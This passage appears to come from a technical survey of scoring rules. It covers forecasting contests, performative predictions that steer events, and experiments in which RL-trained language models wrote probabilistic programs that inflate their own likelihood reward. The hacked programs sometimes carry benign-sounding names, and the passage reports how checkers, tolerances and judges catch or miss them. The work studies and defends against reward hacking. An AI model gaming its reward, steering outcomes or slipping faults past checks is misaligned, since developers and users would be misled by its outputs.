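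Real contestants reason this way. Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, runs an annual contest to forecast an American college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some of them must be equally good for her. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

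(1 + her score − the average score of the others)/n.

These chances always sum to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the example, with 1 − (report − outcome)² as the score, the first forecaster expects a 0.505 chance of winning if both are honest, but only 0.485 if she claims certainty.

The lottery rewards honest forecasts, but even a much better forecaster wins a single round only slightly more often than a worse one. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1. This version requires that learning about one event doesn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which would be unrealistic for the results of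 several states in the same election, for example.

A contest organiser might turn scores into chances of winning by dividing each score by the total. Witkowski and colleagues show that this makes honest reporting suboptimal because the divisor depends on the outcome, much as it does in GRPO. The bias is in the opposite direction from GRPO's, because scores tend to be high when the likely outcome occurs. Dividing by their total therefore gives that outcome less weight, and forecasters do better by shifting their reports towards the unlikely one.

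### Forecasts that influence the event

McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Forecasts that do influence the event are called performative.

Suppose that after a forecaster publishes a probability p, the event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. Only a report of 0.5 is then accurate, because p = 0.2 + 0.6p only when p = 0.5.

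| Report | Probability of the event after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The expected score is −0.25 + 0.2(p − 0.5)², so the accurate report of 0.5 scores lower than any other. A forecaster who says the event is impossible is wrong by 0.2, but her report also makes the event easier to predict, which raises her score by more than the error lowers it.

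Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a report a fixed point if publishing it leads to exactly the probability it states. They prove that every strictly proper score sometimes favours a report that is not a fixed point, even when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome and there is just one fixed point. If the influence is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point. Near a fixed point, a small misreport lowers the score in proportion to its square, while making the event more predictable raises the score in proportion to the misreport itself, so the gain is larger than the loss when the misreport is small enough.

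A weaker influence distorts the report less. If the event has probability 0.21 + 0.3p, the fixed point is 0.3, but the Brier score is highest for a report of 0.15. That report makes the event's probability 0.255, so it is wrong by 0.105. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general limit on this error, which for the Brier score with two outcomes is the strength of the influence times the distance between the report and ½. Here the limit is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which equals the error.

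They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, in which the probabilities depended linearly on the report. The best report under the Brier score was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

Inaccuracy may be the smaller problem if the forecaster can choose between outcomes that matter to people. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. After a forecast of p, the probability of a run is

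p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate forecasts. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, −0.09, although the bank probably survives after one and fails after the other. The best forecast of all is that a run is certain. It has an expected score of −0.054, and the run then happens 94.6% of the time.

### Removing the incentive to steer

For yes-or-no events, the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different proper score. The error at the best report is at most the strength of the influence times the ratio of slope to curvature of G, Savage's convex function for the score. If G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so with an influence of 0.6 and K = 60, the best report is wrong by at most 0.01.

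The drawback is that the penalty for a given misreport varies enormously with the event's probability. With K = 60, a small misreport near ⅔ is penalised about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near ½, so a model trained on this score would barely learn to forecast events with probabilities near ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a tight limit has this defect. The exponential score also still rewards some fixed points more than others. In the bank example, it would reward a forecast of about 90% more than one near 10%, and reversing the sign of K would do the opposite. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

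A more practical approach is to keep the forecaster from benefiting from its influence during training. If each round treats the latest outcomes as given and fits the forecast to them, the model is never rewarded for changing them. In the first example, a report of 0 leads to the event happening 20% of the time, so the next report is 0.2, followed by 0.32, 0.39 and so on towards the fixed point of 0.5. For the bank, the same procedure ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and at 90% if it is above. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the choice of starting forecast affects what happens to the bank.

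Training on past events has the same advantage, since a new forecast can't change a settled outcome. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a model trained only on historical data could still steer events once people act on its forecasts, if it has learned to choose whichever report has the highest expected score. Developers could also unintentionally select for steering by keeping the models that score best once deployed.

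Another option is to ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose health officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the probability of a wave of infections above ½, and distancing always prevents the wave. No single forecast can then be accurate. Boeken and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the forecaster gives one probability of a wave with distancing and another without it, because the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision.

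Conditional forecasts bring back the problem of a forecaster who can choose her own event. Suppose a client will pick whichever of two projects the forecaster rates as more likely to succeed, and their true chances are 50% and 25%. If she reports both honestly, the client picks the first and her expected Brier score is −0.25. If she instead gives the first project 20%, the client picks the second, and her honest 25% forecast for it has a better expected score, about −0.19. Her false forecast is never tested because the client didn't pick that project. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score avoids this problem in general.

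They propose scoring only the part of the loss that comes from misreporting. If the client sees n outcomes after the same forecast p, and a share s of them are successes, the penalty is

(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in s, so on average the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by making the event more predictable. In the first example, the penalty averages 0 for the report of 0.5 and 0.04 for the report of 0. Two outcomes are enough to compute the penalty, but both must come from the same forecast, which is possible for daily traffic but not for the failure of a particular bank.

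*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete by giving conditional forecasts, and rewards each with her own proper score minus the average score of the others. The client believes the most favourable forecast for each project. If one forecaster gives the better project 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the client still picks that project. The liar's expected score is then −0.34 and the honest forecaster's is −0.25, so lying lowers the liar's expected reward by 0.09. Steering the client to a project that is easier to forecast doesn't help either, because the other forecasters' scores also improve.

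The forecasts need to be conditional. In the example with 0.2 + 0.6p, if people act only on the first forecaster's report, she can report 1 and expect a score of −0.20, while a rival who reports 0.5 gets −0.25.

Hudson also trained models in a toy environment that rewarded steering. Models trained on the competitive score didn't learn to steer. In models that had already learned to, training on this score reduced steering faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did. The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover models that search for their own evidence and reach different conclusions.

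## Probabilistic programs whose probabilities do not sum to one, 2026

A parser can easily check whether 0.7 is a valid probability. Checking a report is much harder when it is a program that defines a statistical model, because the model's total probability mass depends on everything the program does with the data.

### Why a language model would write statistical models

Most people with data to analyse are neither programmers nor statisticians, so *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) lets users describe a problem in plain words and has a language model write the statistical models. In one test, the user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. An open-weight language model from Meta wrote 1,024 statistical models in Stan, a programming language for statistics, and 960 of them worked. Many treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain near 36%.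 Others accounted for the fact that consecutive days tend to be alike and put it near 67%, because it had rained on the last three days.

Domke weighted each candidate by its marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the recorded data before being fitted to them. A simple average gave a 57% chance of rain. The weighted average gave 79%, because almost all the weight went to one candidate that modelled dependence over several days.

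Domke did not train the language model. The next step would be to train it with the log marginal likelihood as a reward, so that it learns to write programs that explain data well. Karwowski and colleagues have a larger ambition, an "AI scientist" that states its theories as such programs. Physics, finance and medicine now use different modelling languages, and one language for probabilistic programs might replace them all.

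### From a program to a log score

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with three extra operations. It can sample an unknown quantity from a distribution. It can observe a data point, which adds the logarithm of the point's probability or density under a given distribution to a running total called the score. It can also add any other number to the score directly.

Take three flips of a coin with an unknown chance p of heads. An honest program has two steps:

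1. Sample p from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Observe each flip, adding log p to the score for heads and log(1 − p) for tails.

For a given p, the exponential of the score is the probability of the three flips. The average of this probability over all values of p is the marginal likelihood, Z. If the flips are two heads and a tail, in a given order, Z is the average of p²(1 − p), which is 1/12. If all three flips are heads, Z is the average of p³, which is 1/4.

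The reward, log Z, is the log score of the whole dataset, taken as one outcome. Of the eight possible sequences of flips, the two in which all flips agree have a likelihood of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, so the likelihoods sum to 1. If the coin's true bias is also drawn uniformly, this program's distribution is exactly right and its average reward is −1.94. No program whose likelihoods sum to 1 can have a higher average.

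But the language does not require the likelihoods to sum to 1. Statisticians mostly use these programs to find the posterior, the distribution of p after seeing the flips, and the posterior depends only on the relative values of the likelihoods. Adding ln 10 to the score multiplies every likelihood by ten and leaves the posterior unchanged, so an analyst who wants only the posterior would probably never notice the constant.

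The languages therefore provide the third operation explicitly. In PyMC, a Python library for writing such programs, the function is called Potential, and it is documented as adding "an arbitrary term" to the model's log probability. According to the same documentation, these terms have no effect when the program simulates new data. A program with a Potential can thus simulate ordinary coin flips while giving the same flips likelihoods above 1. Karwowski and colleagues list similar features in Stan, Pyro, Turing and several other languages.

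### When a program hacks the likelihood

Karwowski and colleagues say that a program hacks the likelihood if its likelihoods over all possible data do not sum to 1:

M = Σ Z(y) ≠ 1, where the sum runs over every possible data set y.

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. If the program has other inputs, such as the predictors in a regression, M only has to differ from 1 for one setting of them.

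The definition depends only on the program's total mass, M, and not on the reward or the programmer's purpose, so it covers unintentional bugs and programs with a mass below 1. As with an unnormalised vector of probabilities, the reward includes a bonus of log M, and testing the program on unseen data doesn't remove this bonus.

The table shows several faults applied to the honest coin program. The average is again taken over a uniform distribution of the coin's true bias, so all three flips agree half the time.

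| Program | Reward if all flips agree | Reward otherwise | Average reward | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −1.39 | −2.48 | −1.94 | 1 |
| Adds ln 10 to the score | 0.92 | −0.18 | 0.37 | 10 |
| Counts every flip twice | −1.95 | −4.65 | −3.30 | 0.34 |
| Adds two copies of each flip's distribution | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.14 | 8 |
| Sets p to the observed share of heads | 0 | −1.91 | −0.95 | 2.89 |
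| Observes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The extra score term raises every reward by 2.3, and a larger term would raise it further, without limit.

Adding two distributions is easy to confuse with mixing them. A mixture gives the two distributions weights that sum to 1, so its mass is still 1. A plain sum has a mass of 2 for each flip, so the mass for all three flips is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The fifth program sets p, the chance of heads, to the share of heads in the flips it is supposed to predict. That share is the usual estimate of p, but using it here makes p depend on the result, and each likelihood is the highest that any fixed coin could give that result. The program can also set the chance of heads separately for each flip, to 1 if the flip was heads and 0 if it was tails. Every likelihood is then 1, as it is for the program that ignores the data.

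A coin program that gets a reward above 0 must be hacked, because no probability exceeds 1. As the last two rows show, a hacked program can also get a higher reward than the honest one without ever exceeding 0.

### Why counting data twice sometimes pays

Counting the flips twice squares their probability for each value of p. Squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller, so the mass falls to 0.34 and the reward falls too. For continuous data, the same error can raise the reward, because a density can be greater than 1.

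Suppose a program correctly reports that a measurement follows a normal curve of width 0.1 around a known value. Its average reward is 0.88. If the program observes the same measurement twice, the density is squared, which doubles the average reward to 1.77 and raises the total mass from 1 to 2.8. In a unit a hundred times smaller, the width is 10 and the correct program's average reward is −3.72. Observing the measurement twice then lowers the average reward to −7.44 and the total mass to 0.03.

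Whether this bug raises the average reward therefore depends on the choice of unit. Double counting raises the average reward when the width is below about 0.24, and pushes the total mass above 1 when it is below about 0.28. Between those two widths, a program that double counts has too much mass but still gets a lower average reward than a correct one, because squaring also makes the reported curve too narrow.

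### The same fault in a public contest

People make this mistake without reinforcement learning. In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest to train the best very small language model. Its report, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, describes more than 2,000 submissions over eight weeks and wide use of AI coding agents. The organisers graded submissions in bits per byte, a log score with its sign reversed, so lower was better.

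One submission from March, *Normalized N-gram + Bayesian First-Match + Pre-Enrichment + XSA*, predicted text partly from counts of which tokens had followed the same context before. It first reported 0.3922 bits per byte, but its code divided the correct token's entry by the wrong total instead of by the sum of the entries for all tokens. After correcting the divisor, the contributor measured 1.5134, which was worse than the neural network's score without the counts. The wrong divisor had more than doubled the apparent probability of each byte, on average.

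### Training a model on coin flips

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning finds such programs. They trained Qwen3-4B to write PyMC programs that model three coin flips. For each prompt, they drew the coin's bias uniformly, flipped the coin three times and scored every program on those flips. The reward was log Z, which they estimated from 500 simulated draws and capped at 20. Code that didn't run got a failure reward.

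Each training step used GRPO on five prompts with 160 programs each, 800 in all. One run lasted 29 steps and the other 28. The prompt listed Potential among the functions the model could use, so the model didn't have to discover that it existed.

There were only eight possible data sets, so the researchers could check a program's total mass by estimating all eight likelihoods and adding them up. Every five steps, they checked 5 to 10 programs this way and flagged any whose mass differed from 1 by more than about 5%. The tolerance allows for errors in the estimates, so a program with a slightly wrong mass would pass.

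| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Valid programs with a Potential | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

In each run, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 failed. The highest rewards were between 7 and 20, whereas a program whose probabilities sum to one can't exceed 0. A reward of 20 means the program gave the observed flips a "probability" of at least 485 million. Every program with a reward above 3 had added something to its score.

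The added terms took several forms:

| Term added to the score | Size of the term | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 9.21 | 8.39 |
| −10 ln p | 6.9 at p = 0.5, 69 at p = 0.001 | 20 (cap) |
| A switch that favours p near 0.5 | 10 near 0.5, −1,000 elsewhere | 5.36 |
| −ln p − ln(1 − p) | at least 1.39, very large near 0 and 1 | 11.08 |
| The logarithm of the number of flips plus one | 1.39 | −0.51 |

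The second and fourth terms also contained a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The last program's bonus multiplies every likelihood by four, which shows again why a reward below 0 does not prove honesty.

Some programs combined faults. One observed the flips twice, first under a uniform density and then as ordinary coin flips, and reached the cap. The first observation added nothing to the score, because the logarithm of a uniform density between 0 and 1 is zero. The reward came from a −10 ln p term. Another program computed the chance of heads from the recorded flip, and the check flagged it.

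Many of the added terms had legitimate-sounding names, such as "regularisation", "smoothness" or "bias_prior". Karwowski and colleagues call this camouflage. The names do make the fault harder to spot in review, but they aren't evidence that the model meant to hide anything. Human programmers use the same names for legitimate terms, and the model learned to write code from their programs.

### How much the training changed

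Hacked programs remained a small minority. About one valid program in 270 received a reward above 0 in the first run, and about one in 400 in the second. Most programs with a Potential received rewards below 0, as honest programs did.

Karwowski and colleagues write in their published abstract that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline". For that baseline, they collected 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and an automatic classifier found some kind of exploit in 0.79% of them. Programs with a Potential were clearly more common in the training runs, at 3.5% and 2.7% with invalid programs included in the total, as in the baseline. But the seven models didn't include the one the researchers trained, their individual rates ranged from 0% to 2%, and a Potential is not quite the same as an exploit.

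The problem looks less severe in direct checks of total mass. The highest failure rates in any single check were 12.5% and 20%, but each check covered only 5 to 10 programs, so these rates represent one or two failures. In a larger audit of six coin-flip runs without safeguards, 11 of 961 sampled programs (1.1%) failed.

The first batch, sampled before any update could have changed the model, already contained a hacked program with a reward of 7.62. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary sampling produces these programs, and that the reward then favours them, than that training soon fills a model's output with them.

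Under GRPO, that preference can be strong. If 159 programs in a group earn the same reward and one earns more, the standard formula gives the higher-scoring program an advantage of √159, about 12.6, whether it leads by 2 or 20. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because about a quarter of the programs were invalid and their failure rewards widened the spread. Programs with a reward above 0 were also fewer than the groups, and more than half the groups had none to reinforce. Both effects may help explain why the hacks hadn't taken over after fewer than 30 steps. A longer run could end differently, but these two runs don't show that.

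### Regression

Karwowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with a harder task, in which the same model wrote PyMC programs for a linear regression with three predictors. At step 11, the model produced a program that looks conventional. The program gives the coefficients normal priors and the noise level σ a half-Cauchy prior, a common heavy-tailed choice. It then adds ln σ − 1 to the score, which a comment describes as an optional prior on the residual variance.

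The term multiplies the likelihood by σ/e for each value of σ, the noise level. This raises the likelihood when σ is above e (about 2.72) and lowers it otherwise, so the program gets extra reward only on noisy data. The program's total mass is the prior mean of σ divided by e. This mass is infinite because the half-Cauchy prior has no finite mean, although the program returns a finite likelihood for any particular data set. With continuous data, nobody can list every possible data set and add up the likelihoods, so a finite reward is very weak evidence about the mass.

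A further experiment used Stan, a larger model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) and one predictor. The reward was the log density that the program gave to a new data point after seeing eight others, computed as

log Z(old points and new point) − log Z(old points).

This formula blocks the simplest hack, because a constant that the program adds once appears in both terms and cancels. Adding terms that grow with the data still raises the reward. One program added the squared distance between each point and the regression line to its score, whereas a normal model subtracts half that squared distance. The program therefore gave the highest likelihood to the points furthest from the line. Its reward was 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86, and was finite only because the scorer averaged over a limited range of slopes.

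Other programs in this experiment scored the data twice, but the model may not have found that idea by itself, because one of the prompts contained an example of doing so, introduced as a "high-score pattern".

Over 200 training steps, the share of groups with at least one hacked program tended to rise, but the 95% interval for the trend just included zero. The model kept finding programs with enormous rewards but did not learn to write them regularly. Its output became repetitive, until only about 5% of the programs in a batch were distinct. Most of the repeated programs were valid models with ordinary scores.

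## Safeguards that keep reports inside the domain

Likelihood hacking works because the scorer accepts programs whose likelihoods don't sum to 1. A developer can restrict the language so that every program's likelihoods sum to 1, choose a score that doesn't reward a wrong total, check each program and penalise any that fail, or score each program on data it simulates instead of the likelihoods it states.

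| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted language | Every accepted program has total mass 1, apart from numerical errors | Excludes some legitimate models |
| Score that is proper on a wider class | Extra mass doesn't raise the expected score | The scorer needs the total mass, or the report has to be smooth |
| Check and penalty | Programs with detectable faults lose reward | Missed faults and false alarms |
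| Scoring simulated data | Extra mass doesn't affect the score | Noisy rewards, and the draws must be independent |

### A language without likelihood hacking

The softmax makes it impossible for a network to report token probabilities with the wrong total. Karwowski and colleagues designed a small modelling language that does the same for programs. It has three rules:

1. A program observes each data point exactly once, and can't use the point in any other way before then.
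2. It can't add terms to the score directly.
3. It can't add two distributions together, though it can mix them with weights that sum to 1.

The first rule prevents a program from counting the coin flips twice, ignoring them, or setting the coin's bias from the flips it is supposed to predict. Once the program has observed a flip, it can use the result freely. For example, it could give each flip a (1 + heads so far)/(2 + flips so far) chance of heads. Three heads in a row then have a likelihood of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, the same as under the honest program that draws the bias uniformly.

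If a program branches, both branches must observe the same data points. Otherwise the program could toss a simulated coin and observe a real flip only when the simulated coin lands heads. Its likelihoods for the two outcomes of the real flip would then sum to 1 when the simulated coin lands heads and to 2 when it lands tails, for a total mass of 1.5 on average.

### Why the total mass is 1

The proof is by induction on how the program is built. Each operation has total mass 1 if its parts do:

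1. Returning a value involves no data and leaves the score unchanged, so the mass is 1.
2. Sampling draws from a distribution with total probability 1 and observes nothing, so the mass is 1 again.
3. Observing a data point gives it the likelihood that some distribution D assigns to it. D can't depend on the point, so the likelihoods of all its possible values add up to D's total mass, which is 1.
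4. Suppose part A observes data a and produces a value u, and part B then observes data b and may use u. The likelihood of both is Z(a, b) = ∫ Z_B(b | u) dμ_a(u), where μ_a is the weight that A gives to each u after observing a. Sum over b first. B has total mass 1 for every u, which leaves the total weight of μ_a, and this is A's likelihood for a. Summing over a then gives 1.
5. When a program branches, its likelihood is w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two branches. Both branches observe the same data and have mass 1, so summing over those data leaves w₁ + w₂. This is the likelihood of the part that chose the branch, and that part also has total mass 1.

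For continuous data, integrals replace the sums, and their order can be changed because likelihoods are never negative. The language also replaces invalid settings, such as a negative width for a normal curve, with valid ones, so D is always a probability distribution.

If the true density of the data is q, a program with total mass 1 has an average reward of

∫ q log Z = ∫ q log q − ∫ q log(q/Z).

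The program affects only the last integral, which is the log score's divergence and is zero only when Z matches q. Maximising the reward therefore again minimises the divergence from the truth.

The model must not see the data used to score its program. If it does, it can write the recorded flips into the code and give each a probability of 1. This program satisfies all three rules and earns 0, the highest possible reward for coin flips. In the protocol that Karwowski and colleagues analyse, the scorer therefore draws fresh data after the model submits its program.

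The equation also assumes that continuous data have a density, but rounded data don't have one. Suppose a safe program draws a width σ from a half-normal distribution, then observes a measurement under a normal curve of width σ centred at 7. The curve's height at 7 is proportional to 1/σ, which has an infinite average, so the program gives 7 an infinite likelihood even though its total mass is 1. A continuous measurement would almost never be exactly 7, but one rounded to a whole number often could be, so the scorer should use the probability of the rounding interval instead of the density.

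### What the restrictions cost

Karwowski and colleagues built SafeStan, a checker for Stan that enforces these rules. To see how many existing models would pass, they collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from public sources and used a language model to translate each one. They then ran the original and translated versions to confirm that the results matched.

Of these models, 315 needed no changes and 406 needed only minor ones, such as reordering statements, for a total of 721, or 62%. That share was 88% among the 302 models from one statistician's case studies and 53% among the other 861.

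Two changes would raise the total to a projected 925 models, or 79.5%. Adding a built-in operation for mixtures, which Stan users usually write by adding terms to the score by hand, would admit 40 more models. Replacing flat priors, which spread infinite mass evenly over all values, with wide but proper ones would admit another 164.

A model with a flat prior has no valid marginal likelihood, so anyone who wants to use marginal likelihood as a reward has to replace the flat prior with one of finite width. The choice of width can change the reward considerably. Once the data determine a parameter precisely, making its prior ten times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3.

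Many of the remaining models have likelihoods written by hand, for example for partly observed survival times or counts of recaptured animals. These likelihoods may be valid, but SafeStan can't confirm that they sum to 1. This restriction would annoy a scientist who trusts her own code, but it seems worthwhile for a model trained to increase its likelihood.

### Changing the score instead

A developer who wants to keep the full language could use the mass-corrected log score, log Z(y) − M + 1, where M is the program's total mass. The coin program that adds ln 10 to its score would then average −8.63 instead of 0.37, while the honest program would still average −1.94.

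For most programs, M is impractical to compute exactly, but a scorer that subtracts M instead of dividing by it needs only an estimate that is right on average. With three flips, the scorer could pick one of the eight possible sequences at random and use eight times that sequence's likelihood as the estimate. The errors average out, so the honest program still has the highest expected score.

Dividing by the same estimate rewards overconfidence, because the errors don't average out after the logarithm is taken. Suppose a program gives HHH and TTT a probability of 0.49 each and splits the remaining 0.02 among the other six sequences. Its ordinary log score averages −3.21. Dividing by the estimated mass adds 2.38 on average, which raises its average score to −0.83. The honest program gains only 0.13 and averages −1.80, so it scores lower than the overconfident one.

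Even the subtracted estimate can be very noisy. If most of the extra mass lies on rare data sets, the estimate will usually miss it and occasionally produce a huge penalty. Scores that ignore the normalising constant avoid this problem and give no reward for a constant bonus, but for continuous data they again require the conditions on kinks and edges.

### Checking programs and penalising failures

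Karwowski and colleagues also built SafePyMC, a checker that inspects a PyMC model before scoring and rejects it if it contains a Potential or a custom density, or if its observations aren't tied to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a set selected from the highest-scoring programs and accepted the one honest program it was tested on.

In a larger test on 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had a reward above 0. A numerical audit of 108 of these found evidence of a wrong total mass in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. Neither test measured how often SafePyMC rejects honest programs. Its rules also don't obviously cover a program that computes the coin's bias from the recorded flips and then observes them in the normal way.

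SafeStan was part of a 12-step training run. The model wrote PyMC programs, which software translated into Stan and checked. The translation failed for 5.2% of the programs, which the pipeline discarded. The checks flagged 8 of the run's 4,800 programs. A search for patterns typical of added score terms found seven, and the SafeStan compiler caught the eighth, which branched on the data.

In a separate 12-step run, the language model GPT-5.2 judged whether each program was honest. It flagged 5 of 9,600 programs, and each received a penalty of −100. In the two coin-flip runs without safeguards, about 0.23% of programs had a reward above 0, which would be about 22 of 9,600. The model being trained may have written fewer hacked programs in this run, or the judge may have missed some.

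In direct checks of total mass, none of the 638 programs sampled from three runs with safeguards failed, compared with 11 of 961 from six runs without them. This gives some reassurance, but only 218 of the 638 came from runs with SafeStan. At the failure rate seen without safeguards, a sample of 218 would contain no failures about 8% of the time.

In the Stan regression experiment, SafeStan checked the programs, but hacked ones still earned enormous rewards. So that run can't show how a model behaves when training penalises the programs SafeStan rejects.

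As with malformed forecasts, a rejected program has to receive a lower score than any valid report could. No fixed penalty is low enough under the log score, because a valid program can give the data an arbitrarily small likelihood. Leaving rejected programs out of the update avoids this problem, but then training doesn't discourage them.

### Measuring total mass

Adding up a program's likelihoods over all possible data sets is easy for three coin flips, but 20 flips have more than a million possible sequences.

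The 5% tolerance that Karwowski and colleagues used can also miss faults. One program added ln(1 + e^(−dn)) to its score, where d and n describe the size of the data set. For dn = 3, this term is about 0.049 and raises the total mass to 1.0498, just inside the limit. The numerical check would have passed the program, but the judge flagged the term in the code.

A program with total mass M can beat the best honest program by at most log M on average, so a 5% excess over a total mass of 1 gains at most 0.049. But if the safeguard allows a 5% excess on each data point separately, the gains add up and could reach 4.9 over 100 points.

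For continuous data, the scorer has to integrate to check a prediction's total mass. Integrating over eight new data points at once would be difficult, so the regression experiment scored each point separately, given the same training data. The scorer could then check each prediction with a one-dimensional integral, and it did so for a small share of the programs.

A numerical integral uses only finitely many points, so it returns a finite answer even when the true total is infinite. This happened with the regression program that rewarded large errors. A second test therefore flagged programs whose likelihood didn't fall toward zero at extreme values. Karwowski and colleagues report that it very rarely flagged any.

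The likelihoods are often only estimates. If each of the eight coin-flip likelihoods has an independent error of about 20%, the estimated total mass of the honest program has a standard deviation of 0.08, and the program would fail a 5% check about half the time. The tolerance should be several times larger than the error in the estimated total.

Noise in the reward is less dangerous if the estimated likelihood is right on average. The logarithm of the estimate is then too low on average, by about 0.02 for a 20% error, so a program with total mass 1 can't use the noise to beat the best honest program on average. This guarantee no longer holds if the estimates are too high on average. Even when it holds, training will slightly favour programs whose likelihoods are easy to estimate.

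### Valid programs that fit badly

A program can have total mass 1 and still be a poor model, for example if it fits a normal curve to data with many extreme values. The log score penalises this during training, but someone who wants to use the program also needs to know what is wrong with it.

*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether standard statistical checks can find such faults automatically. One check simulates data from the fitted model and compares features such as the spread, the maximum and the number of zeros with those of the real data. Another measures the log score on new data. A third checks for signs that the fitting algorithm failed. A fourth draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and tests whether the program recovers those parameters.

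The statistical checks were tested on 200 faulty programs covering 14 kinds of error. All ran normally, so ordinary software tests caught none of them. The statistical checks caught 62% without a correct program for comparison, and 78% when the software also fitted a small library of standard models and used the best one as a benchmark. With a known correct program as the benchmark, they caught 88%. The false alarm rate was 2% in each case.

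The fourth check alone caught only 5%, because it tests whether a program is consistent with its own assumptions, without using the real data.

Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from plain descriptions. Of the programs that ran, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) were statistically wrong. The researchers then gave the seven more capable models different kinds of feedback on 98 faulty programs. The models repaired 84% after seeing the results of the statistical checks, 71% after a review by another language model, and 46% with no specific feedback. When told only that the software tests had passed, they repaired 36%, probably because the passing tests suggested that nothing was wrong.

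These checks assume that each program defines a valid joint distribution, so they don't replace a check of total mass. If a program inflates its score by adding a constant, its fitted parameters and simulated data stay the same, so the checks that rely on these would give the same result as they would without the constant.

### Scoring draws

A program's stated probabilities can total 10, but each simulation produces exactly one data set. A score that uses only simulated data is therefore unaffected by the excess probability. In *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner (2023) worked out which proper scores can be computed this way, and they call them "black-box proper".

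Drawing several outcomes from a model and computing the Brier score with their frequencies as the report is improper, because the frequencies vary by chance and the model can reduce that variation by becoming more certain. If an event has a true probability of 0.1 and the scorer takes ten draws, the model gets its best expected score by simulating the event only 5.6% of the time. With five draws, it gets its best expected score by never simulating the event. The ordinary ensemble CRPS has the same bias.

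Two draws are enough for a correct version. The model earns a point for each draw that matches the actual outcome and loses a point if the two draws match each other. If the model's probabilities are p and the true ones are q, its expected reward is

2Σ p_i q_i − Σ p_i² = Σ q_i² − Σ (p_i − q_i)²,

which is highest when p equals q. For a yes-or-no event, the model earns 1 if at least one draw is right and −1 if both are wrong. If rain has a probability of 0.7, honest draws average 0.58, while always answering "rain" averages 0.4.

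The two draws must be independent, because a model that can coordinate them will answer "rain" once and "no rain" once, and earn 1 every day. The program must also simulate the data without access to the actual outcome, or it could return that outcome.

One draw isn't enough for any strictly proper score. With one draw, the expected score is a weighted average of fixed amounts, one for each outcome, so the model does at least as well by always producing the outcome with the highest amount. With a fixed number of draws n, the expected score must be a polynomial of degree n or less in the model's probabilities. This rules out the log score, since a logarithm isn't a polynomial.

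Kimpara and colleagues found a way around this by making the number of draws random. They use the series

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ...].

If the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution with mean α, and T of them miss the actual outcome, then T(T − 1)...(T − k + 1)/α^k is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^k. Replacing each power of (1 − p) in the series for log p with its estimate gives a score whose average is exactly the log score.

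The result can be extremely noisy. With α = 10, ten misses give a score of −1.9, but twenty give −62. The two-draw Brier score is noisy too. In the rain example, its standard deviation is 0.81, compared with 0.37 if the forecaster states 0.7 and the scorer applies the same rule to that number.

In simulations with 10,000 possible outcomes, the average estimate came within 10% of the true value after a total of about 90,000 draws from the model and the target distribution. Using all the draws in one calculation was generally more accurate than averaging over smaller batches. Kimpara and colleagues tested the scores only for evaluation and left training to future work.

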